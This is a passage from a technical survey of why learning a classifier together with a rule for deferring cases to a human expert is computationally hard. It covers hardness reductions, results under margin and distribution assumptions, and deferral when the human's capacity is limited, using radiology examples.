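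The theorem on deferral follows from the translation that adds a column of zeros for the human. If a fast algorithm always reached an error of at most 1/2 − γ when a perfect pair exists, we could use it to distinguish solvable tables from hopeless ones with ε smaller than γ. We would add the zeros to a table, run the algorithm and count the errors of the pair it returns. If the table is solvable, the error is at most 1/2 − γ. If it is hopeless, no pair has an error that low. Khot and Saket proved that distinguishing these two kinds of table is hard.

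Earlier proofs had no such gap because they concerned only perfect fits. Blum and Rivest showed that an intersection that fits every point is hard to find, and in 2004 Alekhnovich and colleagues extended this to learners that may return an intersection of any fixed number of halfspaces. An algorithm that always got 99.9% of the points right would not have contradicted either result.

The theorem still applies only to learners whose output consists of a fixed number of halfspaces. Alman and colleagues group it with other bounds on restricted hypotheses. Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* that no hardness result is known for intersections of a constant number of halfspaces when the learner may output any hypothesis.

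### Where the gap comes from

Khot and Saket start from a puzzle on graphs called Label Cover. The player gives each vertex one of *k* labels. Each edge has two lookup tables, one for each end, that translate labels into *m* colours, and the player satisfies the edge if both ends translate to the same colour. For example, an edge might turn labels 1, 2 and 3 into red, red and blue at its first end, and into blue, green and red at its second. Label 3 at the first end and label 1 at the second then satisfy the edge, since both become blue. Label 3 at both ends doesn't satisfy it, since it becomes blue at the first end and red at the second.

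Label Cover already has a wide gap. It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs in which some labelling satisfies every edge from graphs in which no labelling satisfies more than a share η of the edges. We can make η as small as we like, but a smaller η requires more labels and colours. This gap follows from the PCP theorem, a 1990s result about proofs that a reader can check by sampling a few places, and Raz's parallel repetition theorem, which widens the gap. Khot and Saket use a "smooth" version of the puzzle. In this version, if we pick a few labels at any vertex, most of the edges there translate them into different colours.

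Their reduction carries the gap over from graphs to labelled points in three steps:

1. The points have one feature for every combination of a vertex and a label. For each vertex, the reduction creates a point for every way of writing 1 or −1 in that vertex's *k* features, with zeros everywhere else.
2. It replaces each point with many pairs of twins. In each pair, one twin is slightly nearer the origin and has label 1, while the other is slightly farther out and has label 0. A tiny random shift, the same for both twins, moves each pair.
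3. It projects all the points onto a smaller space, chosen so that every halfspace there has matching weights across each edge. For each colour, the weights on the labels that translate to it have the same total at both ends of the edge.

Suppose first that some labelling satisfies every edge of the graph. We can then give weight 1 to the feature of each vertex's chosen label and weight 0 to all other features. These weights match across every edge, so the projection preserves them. Each point from the first step has a weighted sum of 1 or −1, because only one of its nonzero features has weight 1. For example, with three labels and label 2 chosen, the point (1, −1, 1) has a sum of −1. If one of its twins is 1% nearer the origin and the other is 1% farther out, their sums are −0.99 and −1.01, ignoring the shift, which is too small to matter. All the label-1 points therefore have sums between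 −1 and 1, and all the label-0 points have sums outside that range.

Two parallel boundaries, at −1 and 1, therefore separate the labels perfectly. In the corresponding deferral system, the classifier outputs 1 when the sum is at least −1, and the deferral rule sends cases with a sum above 1 to the human, who answers 0.

Now suppose that no labelling of the graph satisfies more than a share η of the edges, but some function of two halfspaces still gets 60% of the points right. Getting exactly one twin right in every pair would score only 50%, so the function must get both twins right in at least 20% of the pairs. Twins have opposite labels, so in those pairs the function gives them different answers, and at least one of the two boundaries must pass between them. One boundary must therefore pass between the twins in at least 10% of all pairs. In general, if a function of ℓ halfspaces gets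 a share 1/2 + ε of the points right, one of its boundaries passes between the twins in at least a share 2ε/ℓ of the pairs.

One flat boundary has to pass through many narrow gaps. At a given vertex, it must come very close to a large share of the points whose features take every combination of 1 and −1. If many of the vertex's features had sizeable weights, the weighted sums of these points would spread widely, and few would fall near the boundary's threshold. So nearly all the weight at that vertex must be on a few features, which correspond to a shortlist of labels. Without the random shifts, a boundary could avoid this requirement by giving the features no weight, which would let it pass through most of the original points.

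This happens at a fixed share of the vertices. Suppose we choose a label at random from the shortlist at each of them. The third step forces the weights at the two ends of an edge to match colour by colour, and smoothness keeps the shortlisted labels from merging into one colour. For most edges between such vertices, the two shortlists therefore have a colour in common, and the random labels satisfy the edge with a fixed probability. If η was chosen small enough, the resulting labelling satisfies more than a share η of all edges, which contradicts the choice of graph. Therefore, no function of two halfspaces can get 60% of the points right, and the same argument works for any ℓ and any ε.

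Khot and Saket first make the distance between the twins exponentially small, then note that the proof still works when it shrinks only like 1/*n*², where *n* is the number of vertices. So the difficulty doesn't depend on extreme numerical precision.

### Noisy data

The theorem is easier to prove when no perfect pair exists, because the proof can again use a human who is always wrong. Deferring to her never helps, so a fast algorithm that found a pair with error below one half would also find a single halfspace with error below one half.

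In 2006, Guruswami and Raghavendra, and independently Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami, proved that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that is right on a share 1/2 + ε of the examples, even if another halfspace is right on all but a share δ, for arbitrarily small constants ε and δ. For example, even if some halfspace is right on 99% of the examples, it is NP-hard to find one that is right on 51%. By considering a human who is always wrong, Mozannar and colleagues conclude that it is also hard to find a classifier and deferral rule with a combined error of 1/2 − ε, even when a pair with error δ exists.

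This result closed a long-standing gap left by earlier bounds, which Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) list in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*. Amaldi and Kann had shown that guaranteeing more than 261/262 of the best possible number of correct answers is NP-hard. Later papers lowered the fraction to 415/418 and then to 84/85. All three fractions are close to 99%, so until 2006 no one had ruled out an efficient algorithm that always came within 2% of the best halfspace.

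Feldman and colleagues then proved a stronger result: even when a simple checklist, such as "fever and cough and no rash", fits almost all the examples, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that gets more than slightly over half of them right. Combined with the always-wrong human, this means that deferral can be hard on noisy data even when a checklist would be nearly perfect without any human help. *Hardness of Learning Noisy Halfspaces Using Polynomial Thresholds* extends the result for noisy data to learners with more flexible boundaries, whose output compares a polynomial of any fixed degree with a threshold.

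An expert who is always wrong is unusual, and in practice we would reverse her answers. The realizable theorem is more informative about deferral because the human in that setting is useful, and a perfect pair may have to rely on her.

### What each result assumes

The hardness results for deferral rest on slightly different assumptions, because some of the proofs use randomness and others don't.

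| What exists | What the algorithm must find | A fast algorithm would imply |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect pair | A pair with no error on a finite table | P = NP |
| A perfect pair | A pair with arbitrarily small error on new cases | NP = RP |
| A perfect pair | A pair with error at most 1/2 − ε on a finite table | NP = RP |
| A perfect pair | A pair with error at most 1/2 − γ on new cases | NP = BPP |
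| A pair with error at most δ | A pair with error at most 1/2 − ε on a finite table | P = NP |

A result that needs only P ≠ NP is the most secure, because P = NP would imply both of the other equations. Mozannar and colleagues assume NP ≠ RP for the noisy result in their main text, but the proof in their appendix needs only P ≠ NP.

Weak agreement on realizable data needs a stronger assumption because Khot and Saket's second step uses random shifts. A solvable graph always produces a solvable table, but an unsolvable graph produces a hopeless table only with probability at least 9/10.

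BPP is the class of yes/no questions that a fast randomised algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3, whether the true answer is yes or no. It appears in the fourth row because the reduction may fail to produce a hopeless table, and the learner, which sees only a random sample, may fail to find a good pair on a solvable one. Assuming that NP is not contained in BPP is no stronger than assuming that NP differs from RP. If every problem in NP had a BPP algorithm, we could use it to build a candidate solution piece by piece and then check the candidate. A candidate that passes the check is certainly a solution, so this procedure could err only by missing a solution that exists, and NP would equal RP.

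### Experts who are usually right

Most people who receive deferred cases do much better than a coin flip. If a radiologist is right 95% of the time, the system can defer every film to her and have an error of 5% without any training. An error of 1/2 − ε is then trivial to reach, so Theorem 1 as stated does not limit what a fast algorithm can achieve with her.

The experts in the hard tables are much less accurate. Khot and Saket's twins are split equally between the two labels, so a human who always answers 0 is wrong on exactly half of them. But a short calculation turns their theorem into one about accurate experts.

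We can repeat every label-0 row in one of their tables the same number of times, until the label-1 rows make up a share *p* ≤ 1/2 of the rows. For *p* = 1/20, each label-0 row appears 19 times. The human who always answers 0 errs only on the label-1 rows, so her error is *p*. If the original table was solvable, the perfect pair is still perfect, because copies of a row it labels correctly add no errors.

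If the original table was hopeless, take any pair of halfspaces. Let *u* be the share of label-1 rows that the system gets wrong, and *v* the share of label-0 rows that it gets wrong. In the original table, each label accounted for half the rows and the error was at least 1/2 − ε, so

$$\frac{u+v}{2} \;\ge\; \frac12-\varepsilon, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad u+v \;\ge\; 1-2\varepsilon.$$

Copying rows changes neither *u* nor *v*, only how much each of them counts. Since 1 − *p* is at least *p*, the new error satisfies

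$$p\,u+(1-p)\,v \;\ge\; p\,(u+v) \;\ge\; (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

The best pair therefore has an error of zero on a solvable table and at least (1 − 2ε)*p* on a hopeless one, and ε can be as small as we like. Suppose a fast algorithm could guarantee an error of at most *cp* whenever a perfect pair exists, for some constant *c* below 1. We could choose ε so that 1 − 2ε is greater than *c*, run the algorithm and use its error to tell the two kinds of table apart. So unless NP = RP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a reduction in this human's error by any constant factor, even when a perfect pair exists. Setting *p* = 1/2 gives the original theorem.

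For the radiologist with a 5% error rate, this means no fast algorithm can guarantee an error rate of 4.9%, although deferring every case to the radiologist guarantees 5%.

As an example, consider a doctor who misses every case of a rare disease. Among 10,000 patients, 100 have it, and she tells all 10,000 that they don't. She is right 99% of the time. In a solvable table, a classifier and a deferral rule could together find all 100 patients without a single false alarm. In a hopeless table with ε = 0.01, *u* + *v* is at least 0.98, so any pair that finds more of the sick patients must also raise false alarms for a similar share of the healthy ones:

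| Sick patients found | False alarms, at least | Total errors, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 98 |
| 10 | 792 | 882 |
| 50 | 4,752 | 4,802 |
| 100 | 9,702 | 9,702 |

On a hopeless table, finding half of the sick patients means wrongly flagging nearly half of the 9,900 healthy ones as sick. No pair makes fewer than 98 errors on such a table, and the doctor alone makes 100. If a fast algorithm always made fewer than 98 errors on solvable tables, we could use it to distinguish them from hopeless ones.

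The argument also works for a doctor who usually makes the diagnosis, not just for one who never does. Suppose the disease has a common form, which she always recognises, and a rare variant, which she always misses. Of 10,000 patients, 900 have the common form, 100 have the variant and 9,000 are healthy. She finds 90% of the sick patients and is right about 99% of all patients. We can build such a table by adding one feature, a blood marker that is 1 for patients with the common form and 0 for everyone else, and setting all other features to zero for the patients with the common form. In Khot and Saket's solvable tables, a point with only zeros lies between the two boundaries, so the classifier can keep these 900 patients and correctly answer 1, and the perfect pair stays perfect. For the other 9,100 patients, the marker is always 0 and adds nothing to any weighted sum, so the earlier bound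 still applies to them, and in a hopeless table every pair still makes at least 98 errors.

The hospital may know that this doctor misses the variant, but it lacks a way to recognise the patients who have it. In these tables, recognising them takes two boundaries, one from the classifier and one from the deferral rule. Some healthy patients lie beyond the classifier's boundary, and the classifier correctly answers 0 for them. The rest lie beyond the deferral rule's boundary, where the perfect system relies on the doctor's habit of answering "no disease", the same habit that makes her miss the variant.

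The more accurate the expert, the less accuracy the system loses by deferring every case. When *p* is 1%, a perfect pair would be only one percentage point more accurate than always deferring. Whether that difference matters depends on which cases account for it, and here they include every patient with the variant.

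## Does the barrier fall for richer models or well-behaved data?

The theorems so far apply only to learners that must output a fixed number of halfspaces. A hospital may accept any program that predicts well, and it is an open problem whether deferral is still hard without the restriction on output. The hospital's films also probably look nothing like the tables that Khot and Saket built. Some assumptions about the data lead to fast algorithms, but the most helpful ones are implausible for real films.

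### Two halfspaces with unrestricted output

Nobody knows whether an improper learner can learn intersections of two halfspaces in polynomial time. *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2026) reports that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for arbitrary data and that there is no evidence one is impossible. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) still called this a major open question in November 2026. It described some earlier results as plausible evidence of hardness, but the known negative results for two halfspaces apply only to learners restricted in either the form of their output or their method of learning.

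The set-splitting proof applies only to learners that return a pair of halfspaces. Tiegel points to general barriers to proving NP-hardness for improper learners, which may return other kinds of hypotheses, so hardness results for them usually rely on other assumptions, often cryptographic ones.

The standard way to learn a more complex rule is to add features. For example, "opacity between 3 and 6" is a halfspace of opacity *o* and its square *o*², though not of *o* alone, because it holds exactly when −*o*² + 9*o* − 18 is at least 0. A learner can compute all products of up to *t* features and run linear programming on the enlarged table. With *d* features there are roughly *d*<sup>*t*</sup> products, so this is fast when *t* is small. But Sherstov's *Optimal Bounds for Sign-Representing the Intersection of Two Halfspaces by Polynomials* proves that some intersections of two halfspaces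 need *t* to be proportional to *d*, even when every feature is 0 or 1. The enlarged table then has exponentially many columns.

### Guessing a direction

In March 2026 Alman and colleagues published the first algorithm that beats exponential time on arbitrary data. It learns any function of *k* halfspaces in time

$$2^{\sqrt{d}\,(\log d)^{O(k)}},$$

where *O*(*k*) stands for at most a constant times *k*. Their simpler version for an intersection of two halfspaces takes about $2^{\sqrt d}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

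The algorithm addresses the credit assignment problem by looking for a region where the first halfspace, $g_1$, almost always gives the same output. If that output is 1, the label in the region almost always equals $g_2$, and linear programming can find $g_2$. If it is 0, the label is almost always 0. In either case, predicting $g_2$ or 0 inside the region and the more common label outside it is slightly better than chance. Boosting then combines many such predictors into an accurate one.

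To find a region, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It rescales the cases to length 1 and spreads them out with a linear map called a Forster transform, which may discard some cases but keeps at least a share 1/*d*. Afterwards, whatever the boundary of $g_1$ is, at least a share 1/(4*d*) of the remaining cases lie at a distance of at least $1/(2\sqrt d)$ from it.
2. It draws a random direction *z* and hopes that *z* points unusually far towards the side where $g_1$ outputs 1. Most draws don't, so it makes about $2^{\sqrt d}$ of them, again ignoring logarithmic factors.
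3. It selects the cases that lie far along *z*. If the guess was lucky, a case well inside the 1-side of $g_1$ is at least *d*<sup>7/3</sup> times as likely to land in this region as a case on the 0-side.
4. It picks about *d* log *d* cases from the region at random and fits one halfspace to them by linear programming. With a lucky guess, this sample probably contains no case from the 0-side of $g_1$, so a perfect fit exists.
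5. It counts how many training cases the resulting predictor gets right. If the predictor does no better than chance, it draws another direction.

If most of the cases far from the boundary lie on the 0-side, the algorithm uses the region at the opposite end of *z* and answers 0 there. It tries both options on every draw and does not have to identify the lucky guesses, because the count in the last step shows whether a predictor is useful.

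The square root in the running time comes from a trade-off. Let *a* measure how far *z* points towards the 1-side of $g_1$. A short calculation with the normal distribution gives, roughly,

$$\text{enrichment of the region} \approx e^{\sqrt{d}\,a^2/20}, \qquad \text{guesses needed} \approx e^{d\,a^2/2}.$$

The enrichment, which is the factor in the third step, has to be a power of $d$ to outweigh the cases on the wrong side. That requires $a^2$ to be on the order of $(\log d)/\sqrt d$. The number of guesses is then exponential in $\sqrt d \log d$ instead of $d$.

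The result is about growth rates, and the algorithm is far from practical. With the constants in the proof, it needs about $e^{50\sqrt d \ln d}$ guesses, which is fewer than $2^d$ only when *d*, the number of features, exceeds about a million. Better constants might lower that threshold, but even $2^{\sqrt d}$ is about 10³⁰ for 10,000 features.

For more complicated functions of several halfspaces, the algorithm has to find a region where every halfspace is nearly constant. Narrowing the region to make the second halfspace nearly constant can mean the first no longer is, because the smaller region may consist mostly of the few cases that were exceptions for the first. Alman and colleagues show that this happens only if many of the remaining cases lie unusually far from the second halfspace's boundary. The distance of these cases makes the next guess about the second halfspace more effective,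 so the algorithm can restart from a better position.

### Many halfspaces and cryptography

There is strong evidence that improper learning is also hard for intersections of many halfspaces. The evidence comes from public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. Klivans and Sherstov's *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* uses the fact that an attacker can make unlimited training data for such a system by encrypting random bits with the public key. The learner gets the encrypted messages as cases and the bits as labels. If it predicts new labels better than chance, it breaks the encryption, whatever form its predictor takes.

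Klivans and Sherstov applied this to two cryptosystems by Regev, whose security depends on how hard it is to find short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. They showed that an efficient learner for intersections of *d*<sup>ε</sup> halfspaces, for any constant ε > 0, would solve lattice problems widely believed to be hard. Tiegel proved hardness for any number of halfspaces that grows faster than log log *d*, under a stronger assumption about how long lattice problems take to solve. In November 2026, Vardi's *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* extended this kind of result to intersections of sparse halfspaces, each of which uses only a few features.

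These results don't cover two halfspaces. Tiegel also proves a bound for statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, not individual examples. To learn an intersection of *k* halfspaces, they need either exponentially many queries or averages accurate to about *d*<sup>−Ω(*k*)</sup>, where Ω(*k*) means at least a constant times *k*. For *k* = 2, a polynomial number of examples can provide that accuracy, so the bound doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm.

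### What this implies for deferral

We infer the consequences for deferral in this subsection from these theorems. On realizable data, the label always equals the system's answer, (1 − *r*)*m* + *rh*. If we treat the human prediction *h* as one more feature, this answer is a function of three halfspaces: *m*, *r* and the rule "*h* is at least 1/2". The algorithm of Alman and colleagues therefore learns to predict the label from *x* and *h* in less than exponential time, even if the radiologist uses side information.

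The output is a predictor *F*(*x*, *h*) that may be as accurate as the perfect pair, but it takes the radiologist's conclusion as an input, so she still has to read every film.

A hospital could try to skip asking her about some films by first computing *F*(*x*, 0) and *F*(*x*, 1). If they agree, her answer makes no difference. For the perfect pair, the two values agree on exactly the films that the deferral rule keeps. This isn't guaranteed for the learned predictor, because it was trained only on the answers she actually gave. If she always answers 0 on a certain kind of film, the data contain no information about *F*(*x*, 1) there, and the two values may differ for no good reason.

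The guarantee is better if the expert sometimes gives each answer on films with the same features, for example because the patients' records differ. Suppose each answer has a probability of at least *q* on every film, and *F* errs on a share ε of cases. Then *F*(*x*, 0) and *F*(*x*, 1) are both correct on all but at most a share ε/*q* of films, and wherever both are correct, comparing them recovers the perfect deferral rule. With ε = 0.1% and *q* = 5%, the comparison recovers the rule on at least 98% of films. Side information can make it easier to learn whom to ask, although training still takes as long as the algorithm for *F*.

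In the hardness proof by Mozannar and colleagues, the human always gives the same answer, so an improper learner can ignore her. The label is an intersection of two halfspaces of *x*, and the best system is a flexible classifier that never defers. Their reduction therefore can't show that improper deferral is hard unless someone first proves that improper learning of these intersections is hard.

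Allowing richer models removes the proof that learning to defer is hard, but a general efficient algorithm would still be a major discovery. A polynomial-time method that always learned a good classifier and deferral rule, in any efficiently computable form, would settle the open question of whether intersections of two halfspaces can be learned efficiently. If the human's prediction were set to 0 on every example, the learned classifier and deferral rule would together predict the labels of an intersection from *x* alone.

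### Few features

When the number of features *d* is fixed, a flat boundary can split *N* cases in only about *N*<sup>*d*</sup> ways, so trying every split finds a perfect pair in polynomial time.

Noise makes this slower but not exponential. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) shows how to find the best halfspace for any objective by searching through the splits. This takes about *N*<sup>*d*+1</sup> times as long as evaluating the objective once. For deferral, we could nest a search for the classifier inside a search for the deferral rule, which would roughly double the exponent.

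A straight line can split a thousand films with two features in 999,002 ways, counting the choice of which side to defer. With ten features there are about 5 × 10²³ possible splits, and trying them all at a billion linear programs per second would take about 17 million years. The method suits a triage rule based on two or three measurements, but not one based on hundreds of image features.

A cleverer algorithm probably can't keep the number of features out of the running time's exponent. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) proves that a closely related problem, perfectly fitting a network with two threshold units, is W[1]-hard. Under a standard assumption, this means no algorithm for that problem can have a running time in which the exponent on the number of cases stays the same however many features there are.

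### Wide margins

Data have a margin γ if every case, scaled to length at most 1, lies at least γ from each boundary. With a margin, very simple algorithms can learn one halfspace quickly. For two halfspaces, the best general algorithm is more than twenty years old and takes time *d*<sup>*O*(log 1/γ)</sup>, as Diakonikolas and colleagues report in their paper on factorizable distributions. This is polynomial in *d* for any fixed margin. The algorithm outputs a polynomial whose degree grows with log(1/γ), and evaluating it on one new case can also take time *d*<sup>*O*(log 1/γ)</sup>.

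A margin helps partly because it lets the learner work with fewer features. If the margin is wide, few cases cross a boundary when we project them at random onto a space with fewer dimensions. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) uses such a projection, followed by polynomial fitting, to learn intersections of any number of halfspaces.

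*Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (Patel and Vempala, 2026) uses a different method that also relies on guessing the credit assignment. The algorithm draws many cases with label 1 and only a few with label 0, and assumes that the same halfspace is responsible for all the zeros. With two halfspaces and *M* zeros, the probability that this assumption holds can be as low as 2<sup>−*M*</sup>, so *M* must be small. The algorithm then picks a random halfspace that separates the two samples. The margin ensures that enough of the possible choices are close to the true halfspace.

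For *k* halfspaces, the newer algorithm's running time is exponential in $\sqrt{d\,\log(1/\gamma)\,\log k}$, a large improvement when *k* is large. For one classifier and one deferral rule, the older algorithm is faster unless the margin is extremely small.

A margin doesn't remove the barrier for learners that must output a pair of halfspaces. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that Khot and Saket's hardness result holds even with a margin, although the margin shrinks polynomially as the tables grow.

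Hospital data are unlikely to have a wide margin. Opacity and blur vary continuously, so some films will fall just on either side of any threshold, and a strict margin allows no films that close. Patel and Vempala also treat a softer condition, in which a share η of the cases may have label 0 and lie close to the region labelled 1. The error can then rise by η. Under this condition, the learner outputs an intersection of halfspaces, which may contain many more halfspaces than the target.

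### Independent or bell-shaped features

Diakonikolas and colleagues found an algorithm that learns two halfspaces with a margin in time polynomial in *d*, 1/γ and 1/ε when the data are also *factorizable*. The label depends only on a case's position in the plane spanned by the two halfspaces' weight vectors. Data are factorizable if this position is statistically independent of everything else about the case.

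The algorithm first searches for a direction close to the hidden plane, using averages of products of up to three features. It then cuts the data into thin slices across that direction. Within a slice, the position in the plane can vary only along a line, and a line meets the wedge between two boundaries in a single interval. A polynomial of degree 2 is enough to describe an interval, as in the example of opacity between 3 and 6, so the learner can quickly find a useful predictor in each slice.

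For the X-rays, the assumption would hold if only opacity and blur mattered and both were independent of the patient's age, the scanner and every other feature. Portable scanners tend to produce blurrier films and mostly serve sicker patients, so independence is implausible. The theorem is also limited to intersections, which correspond to a human who always gives the same answer.

The 2026 paper by Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma replaces independence with an assumption about shape. A distribution is *logconcave* if the logarithm of its density is a concave function, one that never curves upwards. The normal distribution is an example, as is a uniform distribution over a ball or a cube. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma learn any function of a constant number of halfspaces on such data in time

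$$\text{poly}(d)\cdot 2^{\text{polylog}(1/\varepsilon)},$$

which is polynomial in the number of features and slightly more than polynomial in 1/ε. Before this, the only known method for two general halfspaces on logconcave data took time *d* raised to a power that is itself exponential in a polynomial of 1/ε. The new algorithm also tolerates wrong labels. If the best function in the class has error *opt*, it achieves (1 + *c*) *opt* + ε for any constant *c* > 0 that we choose, at the price of a longer running time.

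This result appears to extend to human experts who don't always give the same answer. When the radiologist answers 0, a perfect system's label is 1 exactly when *m* is 1 and *r* is 0. When she answers 1, the label is 1 exactly when *m* or *r* is 1. Each is a function of two halfspaces of *x*, so we can train one predictor for each answer. The films with a given answer may not be logconcave as a group, but Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma allow data in which many cases have no label, so we can keep all the films and hide the labels of those with the other answer. The two predictors together form *F*(*x*, *h*), with the same limits on saving human work as before.

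Logconcave data have a single peak, so the assumption fails if films of healthy and sick patients form two separate clusters. But a classifier is most useful when its features separate the groups. One version of the algorithm tests the data first and certifies the result if the data pass, but it has to be given in advance the logconcave distribution to test for.

With normally distributed features, efficient learning extends beyond flat boundaries. *Beyond Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns intersections of *k* regions with quadratic boundaries in time polynomial in *d* for each fixed *k*. The exponent grows in proportion to *k*, and a matching lower bound shows that statistical query algorithms can't avoid this growth.

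### Asking about invented cases

Credit assignment also becomes easier if the learner can make up a case and ask for its label, which theorists call a *membership query*. In the dataset with three cases from earlier, (1, 1) has label 1 and (−1, 3) has label 0. A learner can query their midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change of label, and so on. It soon locates the change at (0, 2). That point is on the boundary of the deferral rule and far from the classifier's boundary, so further queries nearby give information about the deferral rule alone. Alman and colleagues list algorithms with membership queries among the successful approaches to restricted versions of the intersection problem. One such algorithm, which Kwek and Pitt published in 1998, runs in polynomial time.

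*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) finds a similar effect for a learner that trains on one population, makes predictions for another, and may decline unfamiliar cases. In one version of this task for halfspaces, the learner must either reach error ε on the new population or detect that the population has changed. With random examples alone, this is at least as hard as learning an intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces. A learner that instead declines individual cases runs in time polynomial in *d* and 1/ε when it can make membership queries.

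A hospital can't easily answer such queries. Software could generate a film with any chosen opacity and blur, and the radiologist could read it, but the film wouldn't come from a real patient, so there would be no true diagnosis to use as its label. Queries are more realistic where an exact procedure can compute the right answer for any input, such as checking whether a proposed schedule breaks a rule.

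### Neural networks and pretrained features

The hardness theorem applies directly when the classifier and the deferral rule are both linear layers on top of a fixed pretrained network. The network turns each film into a list of numbers, called features, and the theorem places no restrictions on their values. The theorem doesn't show that a particular network's features are hard to learn from, since they may never form a table similar to the hard ones.

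Pretrained networks often produce more features than a hospital has films with human predictions. With 2,000 features and 1,000 films, a single halfspace can usually fit any labels, so linear programming finds a classifier that has no training error and no need to defer. This fit is little evidence of accuracy on new films, because the usual guarantees for a halfspace require more examples than features. The computational difficulty returns once there is enough data for a perfect fit to predict accuracy on new films.

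If the hospital trains whole networks, the output is no longer a pair of halfspaces of the original features, and the theorem doesn't apply. Other theorems limit the training of networks with a fixed design. In *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden units fits a table, even when the units respond gradually instead of switching between 0 and 1. They point out that methods that change the network's design during training avoid this barrier. Using a larger network than the data require may also avoid it, just as an improper learner can use a bigger class of rules.

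Klivans and Sherstov's cryptographic argument is harder to evade. It also applies when the labels come from an unknown polynomial-size, two-layer network of majority-vote units. If the lattice problems are hard, no efficient learner of any kind can predict such labels in the worst case. For general networks, then, learning the classifier alone is already hard in the worst case, even without a human or a deferral rule, so the contrast between one easy halfspace and a hard pair does not carry over to them.

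## What happens when people can take only some of the cases?

The systems in the earlier sections could send the radiologist any number of films. A real radiologist has limited time, so a hospital may decide in advance that she will read at most a fifth of the films. Allowing for such a limit doesn't make the general problem of training two halfspaces any easier, because the problem without a limit is the special case where the limit is 100%. A limit can also add a new difficulty, because choosing which cases to give the human can be NP-hard even when the deferral rule can have any form and the hospital knows every relevant probability.

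### Fitting a formula to the cases that remain

De, Okati and colleagues (2019), in *Regression Under Human Assistance*, studied predictions that are numbers, such as a severity score for an eye disease. Each training case has features $x_i$, a correct score $y_i$ and a known human error $c_i$, which is the squared error to expect if a human scores it. The system hands a set *S* of at most *n* cases to humans and predicts the others with a linear formula whose weights are *w*. The aim is to minimise the total loss:

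$$\min_{w,\;|S|\le n}\;\; \sum_{i\in S} c_i \;+\; \sum_{i\notin S}\Big[(y_i - x_i^\top w)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2\Big]$$

The term with λ penalises large weights, which makes this a form of *ridge regression*.

Once *S* is fixed, the first sum is a constant and the second is a bowl-shaped quadratic function of *w*. Setting its derivative to zero gives a system of linear equations with the solution

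$$w^*(S) = \Big(\lambda m I + \sum_{i\notin S} x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_{i\notin S} y_i x_i,$$

where *m* is the number of cases the machine keeps and *I* is the identity matrix.

For example, take four cases with a single feature equal to 1, 2, 3 and 4, correct scores of 2, 4, 6 and 20, and λ = 0. Fitting all four gives a weight of 3.6 and a total squared error of 67.2. If a human takes the fourth case, the weight becomes 2 and the formula fits the other three perfectly.

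De and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by assuming that humans make no errors and setting λ = 0. Handing over a case then adds no error, so the task is to choose which *n* cases to drop so that a linear formula fits the rest as well as possible. This is *robust least squares*, a known NP-hard problem in which up to *n* of the scores are corrupted and the goal is to fit the clean ones. The cases handed to humans correspond to the corrupted scores.

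We can see where the difficulty comes from by starting with the NP-hard subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Take the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11. Build a table with one feature per number:

- Each number gets two cases with a 1 in its own feature and zeros elsewhere. One has a score of 0 and the other a score of 1.
- One further case has the features (3, 5, 8) and a score of 11.

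Humans may take three cases. No formula fits both cases in a pair, so a perfect fit requires humans to take one case from each of the three pairs. The formula must then fit all the remaining cases. Fitting the other case in each pair forces every weight to be 0 or 1, and fitting the last case requires the numbers with weight 1 to add up to 11, as 3 and 8 do. A perfect fit therefore exists exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution.

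As with two halfspaces, each half of the problem is easy once the other is solved. If we know the weights, we should hand over the cases where the machine's error exceeds the human's by the most. *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (2015) gives a matching heuristic for robust least squares, which alternates between guessing which cases are clean and refitting the formula to them.

The two problems are hard for different reasons. Mozannar and colleagues require the deferral rule to be a halfspace. If the rule could pick out any set of training cases, their realizable problem would be easy, since the system could hand over every case the human gets right and fit one halfspace to the rest. De and colleagues allow any set but limit its size.

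Even an approximate answer is hard to find in the worst case. *Hardness and Algorithms for Robust and Sparse Optimization* (2022) shows that it is NP-hard to get within a constant factor of the smallest possible loss in robust regression, even if the algorithm may drop a constant factor more cases than the best solution does.

### What a greedy choice can guarantee

De and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that starts with every case assigned to the machine. At each step, it refits the formula for every candidate case and hands humans the one that reduces the total loss the most. It stops when humans have *n* cases. With *N* training cases and *d* features, the running time is proportional to $n d^2 N^2$.

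The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that handing over a case helps less when humans already have many others. A number α between 0 and 1 measures how far the problem departs from this pattern. If ℓ(*S*) is the total loss after the best fit and ∅ is the empty set, the greedy set satisfies

$$\log\frac{\ell(\varnothing)}{\ell(S_{\text{greedy}})} \;\ge\; \frac{1-\alpha}{2-\alpha}\,\log\frac{\ell(\varnothing)}{\ell(S_{\text{best}})}.$$

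The printed theorem applies the factor to −log ℓ, which is negative under the paper's conditions. The greedy set would then have to beat the best set, which is impossible. The bound makes sense only if the factor applies to the improvement in −log ℓ compared with handing over no cases. Suppose the best set cuts the loss from 100 to 25. The greedy algorithm is then guaranteed to cut it to 50 or less if α = 0, but only to about 88 or less if α = 0.9.

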